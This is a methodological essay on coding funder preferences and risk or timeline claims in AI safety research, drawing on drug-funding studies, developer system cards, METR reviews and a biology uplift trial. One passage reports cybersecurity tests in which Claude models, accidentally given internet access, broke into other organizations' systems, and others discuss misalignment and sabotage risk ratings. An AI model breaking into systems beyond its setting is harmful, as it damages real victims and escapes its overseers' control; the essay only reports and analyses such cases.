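The e-cigarette and tobacco rows are unsurprising, but how to read the pharmaceutical row depends on what one thinks drug companies want. Hendlin and colleagues say drug companies have a substantial financial interest in product substitution, and on that account 71% of the articles suited their funder. But drug companies also sell nicotine patches and gum, which compete with e-cigarettes for the same smokers. Someone who started from that fact would expect drug companies to want opposition, and would report that only 23% of the articles suited their funder.

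Drug industry funding is associated with higher odds of supporting harm reduction (odds ratio 2.18, 95% confidence interval 1.3 to 3.7). This estimate is the same whichever answer drug companies are assumed to prefer, but the assumption determines whether the result means they get the answer they pay for or the opposite one.

Inferring a funder's preference from the conclusions of the studies it paid for would produce an apparent funding effect even where none exists. For example, an analyst might see that articles with drug company money mostly support harm reduction and presume that the companies want that conclusion. Suppose five funders each pay for 20 studies, and a coin toss decides every conclusion. An analyst who assigns each funder the preference that most of its studies support will find, on average, that about 59% of conclusions suit the funder.

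Conclusions can still be evidence against an account of a funder's influence. For example, the figures for drug company funding are hard to reconcile with a strong, successful effort to buy opposition to e-cigarettes. But an analyst can't infer a funder's preference from a set of conclusions and then score those same conclusions against it. An analyst with no other evidence could infer preferences from one batch of studies and test them on a later batch, although this would show only that a funder's studies keep leaning the same way, not that the funder wants them to.

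### Where the obvious guess worked

Mandrioli, Kearns and Bero (2016), in *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias, Study Sponsorship*, looked at 31 reviews of whether artificially sweetened drinks affect weight, and separated reviews funded by the sweetener industry from those funded by its competitors in the sugar and water industries. Conclusions were favorable to the drinks in all four reviews funded by the sweetener industry, none of the four funded by competitors, and 15 of the other 23.

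Grouping the eight industry reviews together would have hidden this split, as grouping did in the statin trials, because 50% of those eight were favorable, compared with 65% of the other reviews.

Eight reviews is a tiny sample, but the contrast with the drug disputes is suggestive. Mandrioli and colleagues recorded who paid for the review itself, whereas the rosiglitazone and calcium-channel studies mostly recorded authors' general ties, such as speaking fees and consulting. General ties also obscured the pattern in the sweetener reviews. Of the 22 reviews by authors with a tie to the food industry, 18 were favorable, and competitors had paid for the other four. The guess also worked in the head-to-head drug trials described earlier, where the company that paid for the trial was again the one that mattered.

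AI safety coders should therefore set p according to who paid for the particular study, and record the authors' other ties in a separate column. This won't correct a wrong guess about what the funder wants, and guesses about what AI funders want conflict.

### What people think AI funders want

The most familiar account is that AI developers, like drug makers, want to hear that their products are safe because they sell them. Abdalla and Abdalla (2021), in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, compare large technology companies' funding of academic research with the tobacco industry's. In a related complaint, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote in a 2024 open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, that AI companies have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight.

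Other critics think developers profit from alarm. Andrew Ng, who co-founded the AI research team Google Brain, told the *Australian Financial Review* in 2023 that some large companies were spreading fear of human extinction to avoid competing with open-source models. Strict rules cost a small rival more, relative to its size, than they cost an incumbent. In 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to get regulation that suited it. Bender and Hanna (2025) make a related argument about publicity in *The AI Con*, that talk of machines powerful enough to end the world is itself a kind of hype.

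These accounts are more compatible than they sound. A company could want people to believe that AI in general is dangerous but that its own model is safe. This would suit a developer that expects strict rules and thinks it can meet them.

Critics make a similar charge against philanthropies. Some of the largest funders of AI safety research entered the field because their donors or staff worried about catastrophe, and critics say these funders favor work that confirms the worry. In 2023, *Politico* reported that Open Philanthropy, a foundation since renamed Coefficient Giving, was paying for fellows in congressional offices. Critics quoted in the article feared that the foundation's network was drawing attention to speculative catastrophes and away from harms AI already causes.

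The philanthropies reply that they want the truth, because money spent on an imaginary danger is wasted, and that they have paid for dissent. The best evidence is probably Open Philanthropy's 2023 AI Worldviews Contest, which offered prizes for essays that might change its views on AI timelines and risk. The winners included *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*, whose title states a reassuring conclusion. The judges had read the essays before they awarded the money, which makes the contest better evidence than a general promise of open-mindedness. But the contest was a small part of the foundation's AI spending, and a funder can reward a good opposing essay while giving most of its grants to people who share its worries.

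Developers also want different things, judging by what their leaders said in September 2026. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, used his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" to call for outside evaluators inside AI companies and for coordination on the speed of progress. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. A few days later, according to ETV Bharat, Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns.

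Coding "AI developer" as one type of funder would repeat the mistake of coding "industry" as one type in drug trials. These statements don't settle the sign of p, however, because Amodei's essay would read much the same whether he was calling for a slower pace out of worry or to help Anthropic.

Some people who own shares in developers also fund safety research. When Anthropic announced its first large investment round in 2021, it named Jaan Tallinn as the lead investor and Dustin Moskovitz as a participant. Tallinn is a major donor to AI safety work, including through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, are the main donors behind Open Philanthropy. Amodei wrote in a January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, that Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. This is good evidence that some safety donors had a stake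 in a developer, but it doesn't show that gains on Anthropic shares paid for any particular grant, or that the co-founders have given the money they pledged. Still, coders shouldn't assume that a philanthropy with such donors is indifferent to how that developer's models perform on a safety test.

### A starting table

The table below gives a working preference for each type of funder and claim. For philanthropies and public bodies, "own method" means a method they paid somebody to develop. "Alarming" under timelines means the funder prefers an early date.

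| Funder | Own model's risk | Another developer's model | Field-wide risk | Timelines | Own method | Others' methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer that has backed slowing down | Reassuring | Unclear | Unclear | Alarming | Reassuring | Unclear |
| Developer that has resisted slowing down | Reassuring | Unclear | Reassuring | Unclear | Reassuring | Unclear |
| Philanthropy founded on concern about catastrophe | n/a | Alarming | Alarming | Alarming | Unclear | Alarming |
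| Government body that tests AI models | n/a | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| General science agency | n/a | None | None | None | None | None |

Some of these entries are close to guesses. The "unclear" for another developer's model is based on the drug disputes. A developer may enjoy a rival's bad press, but a frightening finding about one chatbot can lead to rules for all of them, just as alarm about one diabetes drug might have made doctors warier of its whole class. An early timeline may please investors, but it strengthens the case for slowing down, which is awkward for a company that has argued against slowing down.

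A philanthropy that has paid for a new alignment method presumably hopes it works, but success would weaken the argument that current protection is inadequate. A government testing body's budget depends on ministers taking the risk seriously, but those ministers may also be trying to attract AI companies to the country.

"Unclear" and "none" must be separate codes. "None" means the coders looked and found no reason for the funder to prefer either answer, so p = 0 and the study belongs in the comparison group. "Unclear" means the funder probably has a preference, but nobody can tell which answer it prefers. Unclear cases should stay out of the main comparison, because entering them as zeros would add studies whose funders probably have a stake to the comparison group.

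### Rules for recording a preference

Two people should independently code each funder's preference, unlike in the nutrition study, where one researcher coded all the sponsors. Each entry needs a dated document and a sentence explaining what the document implies about that preference.

Good evidence of a funder's preference includes what it sells or owns, its founding documents, its calls for proposals, its lobbying, and its leaders' official statements. Actions that cost the funder money deserve more weight than speeches, so a company's spending against a safety bill is better evidence than its chief executive's enthusiasm for safety. A critic's theory about the funder's motives is not evidence of its preference, although it can define an alternative account to test. The conclusions of the studies in the sample are not evidence either, for the reason the coin-toss example shows. If the funder's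 interests and statements suggest different preferences, the code is "unclear."

The evidence should also predate the study, because a study can change its funder's mind. Suppose a developer tests its own model, gets a frightening result and then calls for a slowdown. A coder who relied on that call would record p = +1, see that the conclusion was also +1, and count the match as evidence of bias, even though the company had just believed its own research. The best cutoff is the day the funder committed the money, or the day the project began if the authors are employees. When neither date is public, a year before publication is a reasonable substitute. Coders should therefore not use the September 2026 statements to code a paper from 2023.

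Public events can change both what funders prefer and what papers conclude, so it helps to split the sample at important events. Wang and colleagues split theirs at the US regulator's warning about rosiglitazone on July 30, 2007. Before the warning, six of the eight articles with a favorable view of the drug's safety had ties to its maker, compared with two of the nine unfavorable ones. Afterward, 24 of the 27 favorable articles and 11 of the 63 unfavorable ones had such ties. The warning changed the balance of opinion considerably, but the link with funding stayed about the same.

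#### More than one funder

If every funder of a study has the same preference on its claim, the coder enters that preference. If one has a preference and the rest have none, the coder enters the preference and marks the study as mixed, so the analyst can check whether dropping such studies changes the result. If two funders want opposite answers, the study gets a "conflicting" code and stays out of the main comparison. Averaging +1 and −1 to zero would wrongly put it in the comparison group.

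Some individual funders have mixed interests. Mandrioli and colleagues coded the American Diabetes Association as a non-profit, but several companies that make or sell artificial sweeteners support it. They reran their analysis counting the association as part of the sweetener industry, and the link between sweetener funding and favorable reviews remained. When an organization's interests were hard to place, they looked up its main funders. Coders will need to do this often in AI safety, where a small research non-profit may get most of its budget from one foundation.

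#### Employers

If a developer's employees write a paper, the developer is a funder even when the acknowledgments list no grant, because a salary is funding. Judging by counts of industry ties in language research, leaving employers out can shrink the measured industry presence severalfold. But employment should have its own column, separate from other funding. An employee may need the company's permission to publish, while a professor with a company grant usually doesn't, so the two groups could lean toward the company's preferred answer by different amounts. Wang and colleagues used separate categories for a company that funded the article, employed the author, funded the author's other research, or paid the author for things like consulting and lectures.

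University employers normally get "none," unless the paper comes from a center that an interested funder set up. Then the center's funder counts.

#### Missing disclosure

A paper that names no funder should get its own code, "not disclosed," because a missing disclosure is weak evidence of independence. Only 108 of the 202 rosiglitazone articles had a conflict of interest statement. Of the 90 articles whose authors had ties, 21 didn't mention them, and three of those 21 declared no conflicts. In the sweetener study, 13 reviews disclosed no funding, and eight of these had authors with undisclosed ties to the food industry.

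Wang and colleagues found the missing ties by checking each author's other publications from within two years of the article and searching the web for the author's name with terms such as "honoraria." Coders of AI safety papers can do the same, and can also search the public grant lists that some philanthropies keep. But those lists make philanthropic money easier to find than a developer's consulting fees. Similarly, Hendlin and colleagues suspect that drug company funding was the most common kind in their sample of tobacco research partly because authors were less embarrassed to disclose it.

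How the analyst treats papers with no disclosed funder can change the size of the gap between a developer's studies and others. Suppose 30 of a developer's 100 studies are alarming. A group of 100 other studies includes 60 with disclosed, disinterested funders, of which 36 are alarming (60%), and 40 with no disclosed funder, of which 14 are (35%). If the analyst puts all 100 in the comparison group, half of it is alarming and the gap is 20 points. If the analyst leaves out the undisclosed papers, the gap is 30 points. The analyst should report both gaps. Assigning some of the 40 to developers because their results resemble those of the developer's studies would again mean inferring the funder from the conclusion, even if it seems natural to suspect that developers secretly paid for them.

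Mandrioli and colleagues made this check too. When the comparison group included reviews with undisclosed funding, the sweetener industry's reviews were 1.52 times as likely to reach a favorable conclusion (95% confidence interval 1.14 to 2.06). Without those reviews, the ratio was 1.42 (0.95 to 2.14), which is consistent with no difference.

### Running the analysis under each account

Andrew Ng and *A Right to Warn* give conflicting accounts of what AI companies want, and careful documentation won't resolve the conflict. The analyst should therefore fill in the preference column once for each serious account and repeat the comparison each time.

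Suppose we have 100 studies each from developers, philanthropies and a comparison group, all making claims about field-wide risk, and none reaches a neutral conclusion. The conclusion is alarming in 40 of the developers' studies, 75 of the philanthropies' and 55 of the comparison group's.

| Account | Developers' studies that suit them | Comparison group leaning the same way | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
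| Developers want reassurance, philanthropies want alarm | 60% | 45% | +15 points |
| Developers want alarm, philanthropies want alarm | 40% | 55% | −15 points |
| Developers want reassurance, philanthropies want the truth | 60% | 35% | +25 points |
| Developers want alarm, philanthropies want the truth | 40% | 65% | −25 points |

If the philanthropies want only the truth, their 100 studies join the comparison group, which then has 130 alarming conclusions out of 200. That makes the developers' studies look more unusual, although those studies haven't changed. If the philanthropies prefer alarming conclusions, 75% of their studies reach the answer they prefer, which is 20 points above the share of alarming conclusions in the original comparison group.

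The analyst can state firmly that developers' studies are less alarming than the comparison group's in all four rows. Whether developers are getting the answer they want depends on which account of their motives is right, and a paper that reported only the first row would present a contested view of the industry as a finding. I would publish each funder's share of alarming studies first, since those shares don't depend on any account of motives, and then the table.

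### Pressure and selection

A funder can end up with conclusions it prefers by pressuring researchers, who soften or sharpen what they write to keep their funding. It can also choose researchers who already agree with it, in which case they don't change what they write. Researchers do some of the choosing themselves, since a person who thinks AI could cause a catastrophe is more likely to apply to a foundation that shares the fear.

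The medical studies could not establish whether company money changed authors' positions or went to authors who already held them. Schafer, writing for CAUT, notes that nobody knows whether supporters of calcium-channel antagonists got company money before or after they took their positions. Wang and colleagues say that authors who already liked rosiglitazone may have been more likely to form relationships with its maker. They add that specialty could matter, because endocrinologists, who treat diabetes, are more likely than cardiologists to have ties to companies that make diabetes drugs, and cardiologists may worry more about heart attacks.

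Suppose that half the researchers in a large field would reach alarming conclusions without pressure from a funder. One funder picks 100 of them at random and pressures them until 20 of the 50 reassuring ones change their conclusions. Another funder picks 70 who would reach alarming conclusions anyway and 30 who would reach reassuring ones, and applies no pressure. Both end up with 70 alarming studies and 30 reassuring ones. The codes are identical because d describes the text and p describes the funder, and neither records what the researcher would have written with different funding.

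AI safety is still a small field, so selection also changes the comparison group. If 100 of 200 researchers are alarmed and a funder hires 100 people, 70 of them alarmed, only 30 of the remaining 100 are alarmed, and the gap is 40 points. If the funder had instead hired equally from both groups and reached 70% through pressure, the remaining researchers would still split evenly and the gap would be 20 points. The larger gap doesn't show that selection occurred, though, because an analyst who sees 70% and 30% doesn't know how the field would have divided without the funder.

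Following the same researchers over time would help distinguish selection from pressure. Selection is the better explanation if they reach the same sort of conclusion before and after a grant, and pressure becomes more plausible if their conclusions move toward the new funder's preference. Coders should therefore record the date each researcher first took the funder's money whenever they can find it. Even then, a researcher may have changed their mind first and changed funders as a result.

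The remedy for a lopsided literature depends on whether funders pressure researchers or hire only those who already agree with them. Contracts that guarantee the right to publish may protect researchers from pressure, but they don't address selective hiring. The field needs funders who disagree with one another to address that.

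## Coding claims about how large a risk is

Medical coders usually give each paper one code, but a single sentence about AI risk can be both reassuring and alarming. The summary of METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) contains such a sentence. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, agreed with the developer Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

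Coders should therefore code individual claims rather than whole papers. A claim compares one danger from one system with one reference point. If any of these three changes, even in the middle of a sentence, a new claim begins.

A long document can contain hundreds of claims, so the codebook has to limit which ones count. A sensible limit is the abstract or executive summary plus the conclusion, because that is where authors put what they most want readers to remember. One person should mark the claims before anyone classifies them, since otherwise two coders may disagree only because they picked different sentences.

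### What to record for each claim

Each claim gets seven entries:

- Hazard: the harm in question, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks.
- System: the model and version.
- Safeguards: on, off or not stated.
- Setting: a test, real use, or a test that affected real systems.
- Reference point: what the authors compare the danger with.
- Direction: a code from −2 to +2.
- Stated confidence: firm, tentative or not stated, going by the authors' own words.

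| Direction | Danger compared with the reference point |
|---|---|
| +2 | Much greater |
| +1 | Somewhat greater |
| 0 | About the same, or the evidence doesn't settle it |
| −1 | Somewhat smaller |
| −2 | Much smaller |

The funding analysis uses only the sign, so +1 and +2 both become d = +1. The extra scale points help check whether a funder's studies differ in strength as well as direction.

Any line between "somewhat" and "much" is arbitrary, so the codebook should fix it in advance. One workable rule is to use a 2 when the numbers differ by at least a factor of two, or when the authors use a word like "far". For example, in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, a report on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic judged that the model "remains far from substituting for our research scientists and engineers," which is a −2 against the standard of a human researcher.

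Coders should record hedges under confidence rather than direction, so "The danger is probably much greater" is a tentative +2, not a +1. Words like "unlikely" are harder to code because they usually describe the size of the risk itself. In the contents list of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), one main claim is that severe, pervasive misalignment that no one has noticed is "very unlikely", but in two of the four supporting claims it is only "somewhat unlikely". (Misalignment means that a model acts on aims its developer didn't intend.) These ratings may be consistent, since several moderate arguments can add up to a strong one. Coders should classify the main claim as written rather than average it with the supporting claims.

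#### Why safeguards and setting need their own entries

The safeguards entry can reverse a code. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with stricter and looser safeguards, respectively. The card uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known types of weapon, and CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones.

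Anthropic judged that the model had CB-1 abilities, which is alarming relative to that threshold. It also judged that its protections, such as classifiers that detect dangerous requests, keep the catastrophic risk in this category low but not negligible. A coder who did not record the safeguards would have a +1 and a −1 for the same weapons and could not explain the difference.

Confidence also varies within this card, though the direction is +1 in both the summary and the body. In the summary, Anthropic makes the firm claim that the model has CB-1 abilities. Its claim in the body is tentative, because it calls the question hard to answer with full confidence and explains that it has "conservatively treated" earlier models as having those abilities.

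The setting entry needs a third option besides tests and real use. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cybersecurity tests in which Claude models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access. A configuration mistake had connected them to the open internet, and they broke into other organizations' systems. Coding these cases as ordinary tests would leave out the real victims. The models also ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its released models, so coding the cases as real use would suggest that the public versions had broken into those systems.

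### One rating, three directions

In the Opus 5.5 card, dated September 22, 2026, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment "low". Two months earlier, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 had put the risk at "very low", based on the rating of an earlier model, Fable 5. The September rating can get any of three signs:

| Reference point for "low" | Direction |
|---|---|
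| The middle of a scale from very low to very high | −1 |
| The company's August report, which also had "low" | 0 |
| The July rating, "very low" | +1 |

Each of these codes is valid. In the September card, Anthropic compares its assessment with the one in the August report, since it wrote that its assessment "remains" low. A reader who wants to know whether the danger has grown since July would use the third row, and one who wants to know whether Anthropic considers its model safe enough would use the first.

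Coders should first record the authors' own reference point. They should then also classify every claim against a single reference point, set in the codebook for the whole analysis. If some papers are judged against a fixed scale and others against last year's model, conclusions may appear to differ by funder only because the authors chose different comparisons.

A fixed scale would miss most of the change in Anthropic's risk ratings. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk from the company's models "very low, but not fully negligible". Every rating mentioned here, from then to September 2026, is on the low side of the scale and would count as reassuring. Comparing each rating with the one before it picks up the increase, but a developer that moved from "very high" to "high" would then look reassuring even though it still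 rated the risk as high.

The Fable 5.1 card is the first system card to show the rating rise from "very low" to "low". In it, Anthropic attributed the rise to increased uncertainty after the cybersecurity incidents, so the rise also doesn't mean that the company had measured a greater danger. The direction is still +1, because the rating went up, but the coder should copy Anthropic's reason into the confidence entry.

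Sometimes authors give both comparisons at once. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 rated the risk very low, "though higher than for previous Sonnet models." This makes two claims, one reassuring and one alarming. The July rating had a similar qualification, which thezvi's *Claude Opus 5* quotes as "very low, but higher than for models released before Mythos Preview".

Claims being compared must also concern the same hazard. Anthropic's launch page, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), reports that the model had the best scores to date on the company's automated behavioral audit, which runs Claude through thousands of simulated scenarios. Opus 5.5 looks better than its predecessors on behavior in tests, while catastrophic risk looks worse than in July. These claims are compatible because the audit is only part of the evidence for the risk rating.

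Coders should also save the version of each document they read. Anthropic (2026) corrected the misalignment rating in the summary of its card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 from "low" to "very low" to match the body, according to a change log dated June 25, 2026. A coder comparing that summary with the "low" rating for Fable 5.1 would enter 0 using the uncorrected version and +1 using the corrected one.

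Developers can sometimes influence what outside reviewers publish about them. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). It redacted nothing, and METR made minor changes after the company's feedback without altering its conclusions. Coders should base the direction code on the published text and note the veto right in the funding record.

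### Getting one code per paper

Some analyses need one code per paper, for example to compare their figures with those of the medical studies. The codebook can derive it with a fixed rule:

1. Keep only the claims about the hazard that the analysis covers, coded against the analysis's reference point.
2. If the authors present one of these as their overall conclusion, use its code.
3. Otherwise put the codes in order and take the middle one. With an even number of claims, take whichever of the two middle codes is closer to zero, or 0 if they have opposite signs.
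4. Mark the paper "mixed" if it has both alarming and reassuring claims.

Suppose the analysis asks whether models have reached their developers' weapons thresholds. In the Opus 5.5 card, Anthropic treated the model as having reached CB-1 (+1) but not CB-2 (−1), and gave no overall verdict. The card gets a code of 0, marked as mixed. Without the mark, the card would look the same as a paper that found no change in risk, even though Anthropic thinks the model may be able to help people make known weapons.

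It is better to analyze individual claims where possible, but long documents can then dominate the results. Suppose one system card has 30 reassuring claims and nine short papers have one alarming claim each. If every claim counts equally, the alarming share is 23% (9 of 39). If every document counts equally, so that each claim in the card counts for one thirtieth, the share is 90%. Weighting documents equally is the safer default. The margin of error also has to account for the tendency of claims from the same document to agree.

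### A laboratory trial that can go either way

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of whether AI helps beginners do laboratory work that could be misused. In the trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt five tasks. Together the tasks model building a virus from its genetic sequence, although the trial used only harmless materials. One group had the internet, and the other also had large language models (LLMs, the technology behind chatbots) from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off.

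Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) finished the three core tasks, which was the main outcome. The risk ratio was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. More people in the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8% compared with 55.3%), but this difference could be due to chance (P = 0.059).

Because so few people finished, the team also fitted a statistical model that pooled all five tasks, which they had not planned before the trial. They estimated that the success rate on a typical task was 1.42 times as high with AI as without it, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues concluded that the AI models "did not substantially increase" completion of complex procedures but "were associated with a modest performance benefit."

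The hazard, system and setting are the same throughout, and the safeguards were off. The remaining entries differ:

| Part of the paper | Reference point | Direction | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main result: 5.2% with AI, 6.6% without | Group without AI | 0 (not settled) | Tentative |
| Later estimate: 1.42 times the success rate | Group without AI | +1 | Tentative |
| Conclusion: no substantial increase | A substantial increase | −1 | Firm |
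| Conclusion: a modest benefit | Group without AI | +1 | Tentative |

The second row is debatable because the interval includes the possibility of no effect. It gets a +1 because Hong and colleagues say the estimate suggests a modest benefit, and the code follows what authors state. It would get a 0 under a stricter codebook that required the interval to rule out no effect.

The first half of the conclusion is firmer than the main result supports. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that the trial was too small. They had expected 18.8% to finish without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Coders shouldn't correct the conclusion for this, because researchers studying funding effects may want to measure the gap between a result and its conclusion.

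If an analysis needs one code for the paper, that code depends on the reference point. Comparing the result with the group without AI gives +1, and comparing it with a substantial increase gives −1. A third option is to compare it with forecasts. Experts and superforecasters (people with strong records of prediction) had expected 12% of participants to finish without AI and 27% to finish with it. In fact, 5.2% finished with AI, which is a −2 compared with the 27% forecast.

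#### Who paid for the trial

The Frontier Model Forum (an industry body of AI developers), Sentinel Bio (a philanthropy that works on biological threats) and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation funded the study. The first two each had a representative on the advisory board, which was consulted about the design and authorized publication. Funders had no authority over the design. Hong and colleagues thank staff at several developers for helping to design and run the study.

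Going by the starting table for funder preferences, developers would probably like to hear that their models don't help anyone build a virus, while a philanthropy concerned about biological catastrophe may expect the opposite. If evidence about these particular funders supports that guess, the study gets the "conflicting" code and is left out of the main comparison, which is a pity because the trial is unusually careful.

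### Rules for sentences that are hard to place

#### Null results

A study that finds no difference is reassuring only if it could have detected a difference large enough to matter. The codebook should specify that size in advance as the reference point. If the reference point is a doubling of the success rate, Hong and colleagues' main result is coded 0, because its interval runs up to 2.62 and a doubling is still possible. If 60 of 1,000 people had finished in each of two groups, the interval would be about 0.71 to 1.41, which excludes a doubling, so the code would be −1.

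The same goes for searches that find nothing. Anthropic first found three of its four cybersecurity incidents by scanning about 141,000 test transcripts. That scan missed some transcripts with internet access, including the one with the fourth incident. The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. This second finding can get a −1 because the company describes a broad search that also found all four known incidents again. A statement like "We have seen no such behavior" should get a 0 if it doesn't say where anyone looked.

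#### A dangerous ability with no claim about harm

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to AI raised beginners' accuracy on computer-based biology tests from about 5% to over 17%. The paper's headline figure of 4.16 times appears to be an odds ratio, so accuracy was about 3.4 times as high. With either figure, the claim is coded +2 for ability in a test, compared with beginners who had only the internet.

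When a study finds that AI helps beginners with biology tasks, coders should enter that ability as the hazard rather than score the study +2 for biological attacks. They should leave real-world harm blank unless the authors make a claim about it. In Hong and colleagues' trial, AI made much less difference when beginners had to handle actual cells. An analyst who ignored the setting would think the two studies contradict each other.

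#### Conditional claims

Authors who write "If an AI system escaped its developer's control, it could shut down power grids" aren't claiming that an escape is likely. The coder should record the condition, and should leave the claim out of the main analysis unless the authors also say that the condition holds or how likely it is.

The Fable 5.1 card has a harder example. Anthropic describes a type of system that people rely on heavily, that has access to sensitive assets, and that can act on its own and hide that it is doing so. It says such a system could plausibly make a later global catastrophe substantially more likely if directed toward that goal. Anthropic states that Mythos 5.1 fits this description, which satisfies part of the condition. But it doesn't claim that anything has directed the model toward such a goal, so the claim is still conditional. The rating to code is Anthropic's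 overall rating of the risk, which is "low".

#### "Cannot rule out"

Taken literally, "we cannot rule out that the model helps novices make weapons" describes the limits of the authors' tests, so it gets a 0 by default. It gets a tentative +1 if the authors had ruled the danger out for an earlier model or if they now act as if a threshold has been crossed. Anthropic's CB-1 judgment meets the second condition, because the company was unsure whether the model had crossed the threshold but applied the matching protections anyway.

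METR's "plausible" is a stronger claim than "cannot rule out" because it gives the possibility some positive weight. It gets a tentative +1 against the early warning threshold without a further test.

#### Calls for caution

Hong and colleagues end by arguing that biosecurity policy should adapt as new evidence comes in. Someone who thinks the danger is small could agree with this recommendation. If a statement calls for more testing, monitoring or care without asserting a level of risk, the coder gives it no direction code and copies it into the recommendation column. It shouldn't get a 0 either, because a 0 means the authors compared the danger with something.

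### Should coders have a neutral option?

The physicians who rated antipsychotic trials on a six-point scale had to pick a side, while the coders of tobacco harm reduction articles could choose a neutral or mixed category, and both approaches have drawbacks.

Without a neutral option, coders have to assign a direction to papers that don't have one, and may rely on their own opinions to do it. Suppose that of 100 papers, 30 are clearly alarming, 30 are clearly reassuring and 40 are neither. Coders who worry about AI might code 28 of those 40 as alarming, for a total of 58 alarming papers. Coders who don't worry might code only 12 of them as alarming, for a total of 42. The two teams would report opposite majorities from the same papers. With a neutral option, both could have reported 30 alarming, 30 reassuring and 40 neutral.

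But a neutral option can hide a real but slight lean. Suppose two funders each pay for 100 papers with that same split. Of the first funder's 40 neutral papers, 30 lean slightly toward alarm, compared with 10 of the second's 40. The three-way count would be the same for both funders, while coders forced to choose a side would count 60 alarming papers for the first and 40 for the second. Coders in a hurry may also use the neutral option to avoid a difficult decision.

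A version of Mythos 5.1 trained to be helpful without the usual safeguards was tested on whether it could run covert influence campaigns, and it scored within the range for one of Anthropic's harm thresholds. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the test seemed too easy to distinguish between strong models and used simulated people as targets. Those are good reasons, but a developer with worse reasons could also call its result inconclusive. The coder should enter 0 for the conclusion, marked "not settled", and a separate +1 for the score.

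The best compromise is to ask coders two questions. They first choose from the full scale, including 0. For each 0, they then say which way they would lean if they had to choose, and that answer goes in its own column. The main analysis uses the first answers. If a difference between funders appears only when the analyst adds the second answers, it depends on the coders' weakest judgments, and the analyst should say so.

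## Coding claims about when advanced AI will arrive

Coding a forecast such as "AGI will arrive in 2040" requires a reference point, just as coding a risk estimate does. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a loose name for AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.) For a date, the reference point is what other forecasters expected at the time. The coder also has to know which event the author means and how likely the author thinks it is to happen by that date.

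Small differences in how the event is defined can move the forecast date by decades. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) describes a survey of 1,580 AI researchers by AI Impacts, a research group. Their combined answers gave a 50% chance that by 2042 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. When the question was about automating every occupation, the 50% date was 2098. AI Impacts says it isn't clear why the two dates are so far apart. A paper that forecasts 2060 would count as late if compared with 2042 but early if compared with 2098.

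The probability matters because one forecast contains many dates. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, assuming that it arrives this century. Someone could quote 2039 or 2065 depending on whether they wanted an early or a late date.

Other forecasters' expectations also change. The first date in AI Impacts' survey was 2061 when the group began asking in 2016, so a forecast of 2045 was early then but slightly late by the end of 2024.

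Coders can't assign a direction to some published dates because the predicted event is undefined. Lee (2026) points out in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* that the investor Nathan Benaich ended the list of predictions in his latest *State of AI Report* with "AGI 2027" and didn't define AGI. Coders should mark such a claim "event not defined" and leave it out of the comparison.

### What to record for each forecast

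Each forecast gets eight entries:

- Event: the author's definition, copied in full.
- Probability: a median (the date by which the author thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened), another percentile, a chance by a fixed date, or not stated.
- Conditions: anything the author assumes, such as no new regulation.
- Date made: when the author formed the forecast, which may be long before publication.
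- Kind: a forecast, a scenario or a trend extrapolation.
- Reference forecast: another forecast of the same event, made at about the same time.
- Gap: how many years earlier or later the author's date is than the reference.
- Presentation: whether the author treats the date as good news, bad news, both or neither.

Coders should copy the definition because labels like "AGI" can refer to different events. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, forecasts at least three. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) covers the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group also forecasts a Superhuman AI Researcher, which would make a company's human researchers unnecessary, and an AI that could automate all white-collar work. *Quickly, There’s No Time*, by thezvi, lists things people might mean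 by "timelines", ranging from an AI with particular abilities to the death of everyone.

Some authors give the probability that advanced AI will arrive by a fixed date instead of a median arrival date. Inc. Russia, a business news site, reported in November 2026 that Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, had raised his estimate of the chance of AGI before 2028 from 50% to 65%. His median must now fall before 2028, but the estimate doesn't show how much earlier. If the reference forecast includes a probability for the same date, the coder should compare the probabilities. Otherwise the coder can assign a direction only when the reference median is 2028 or later.

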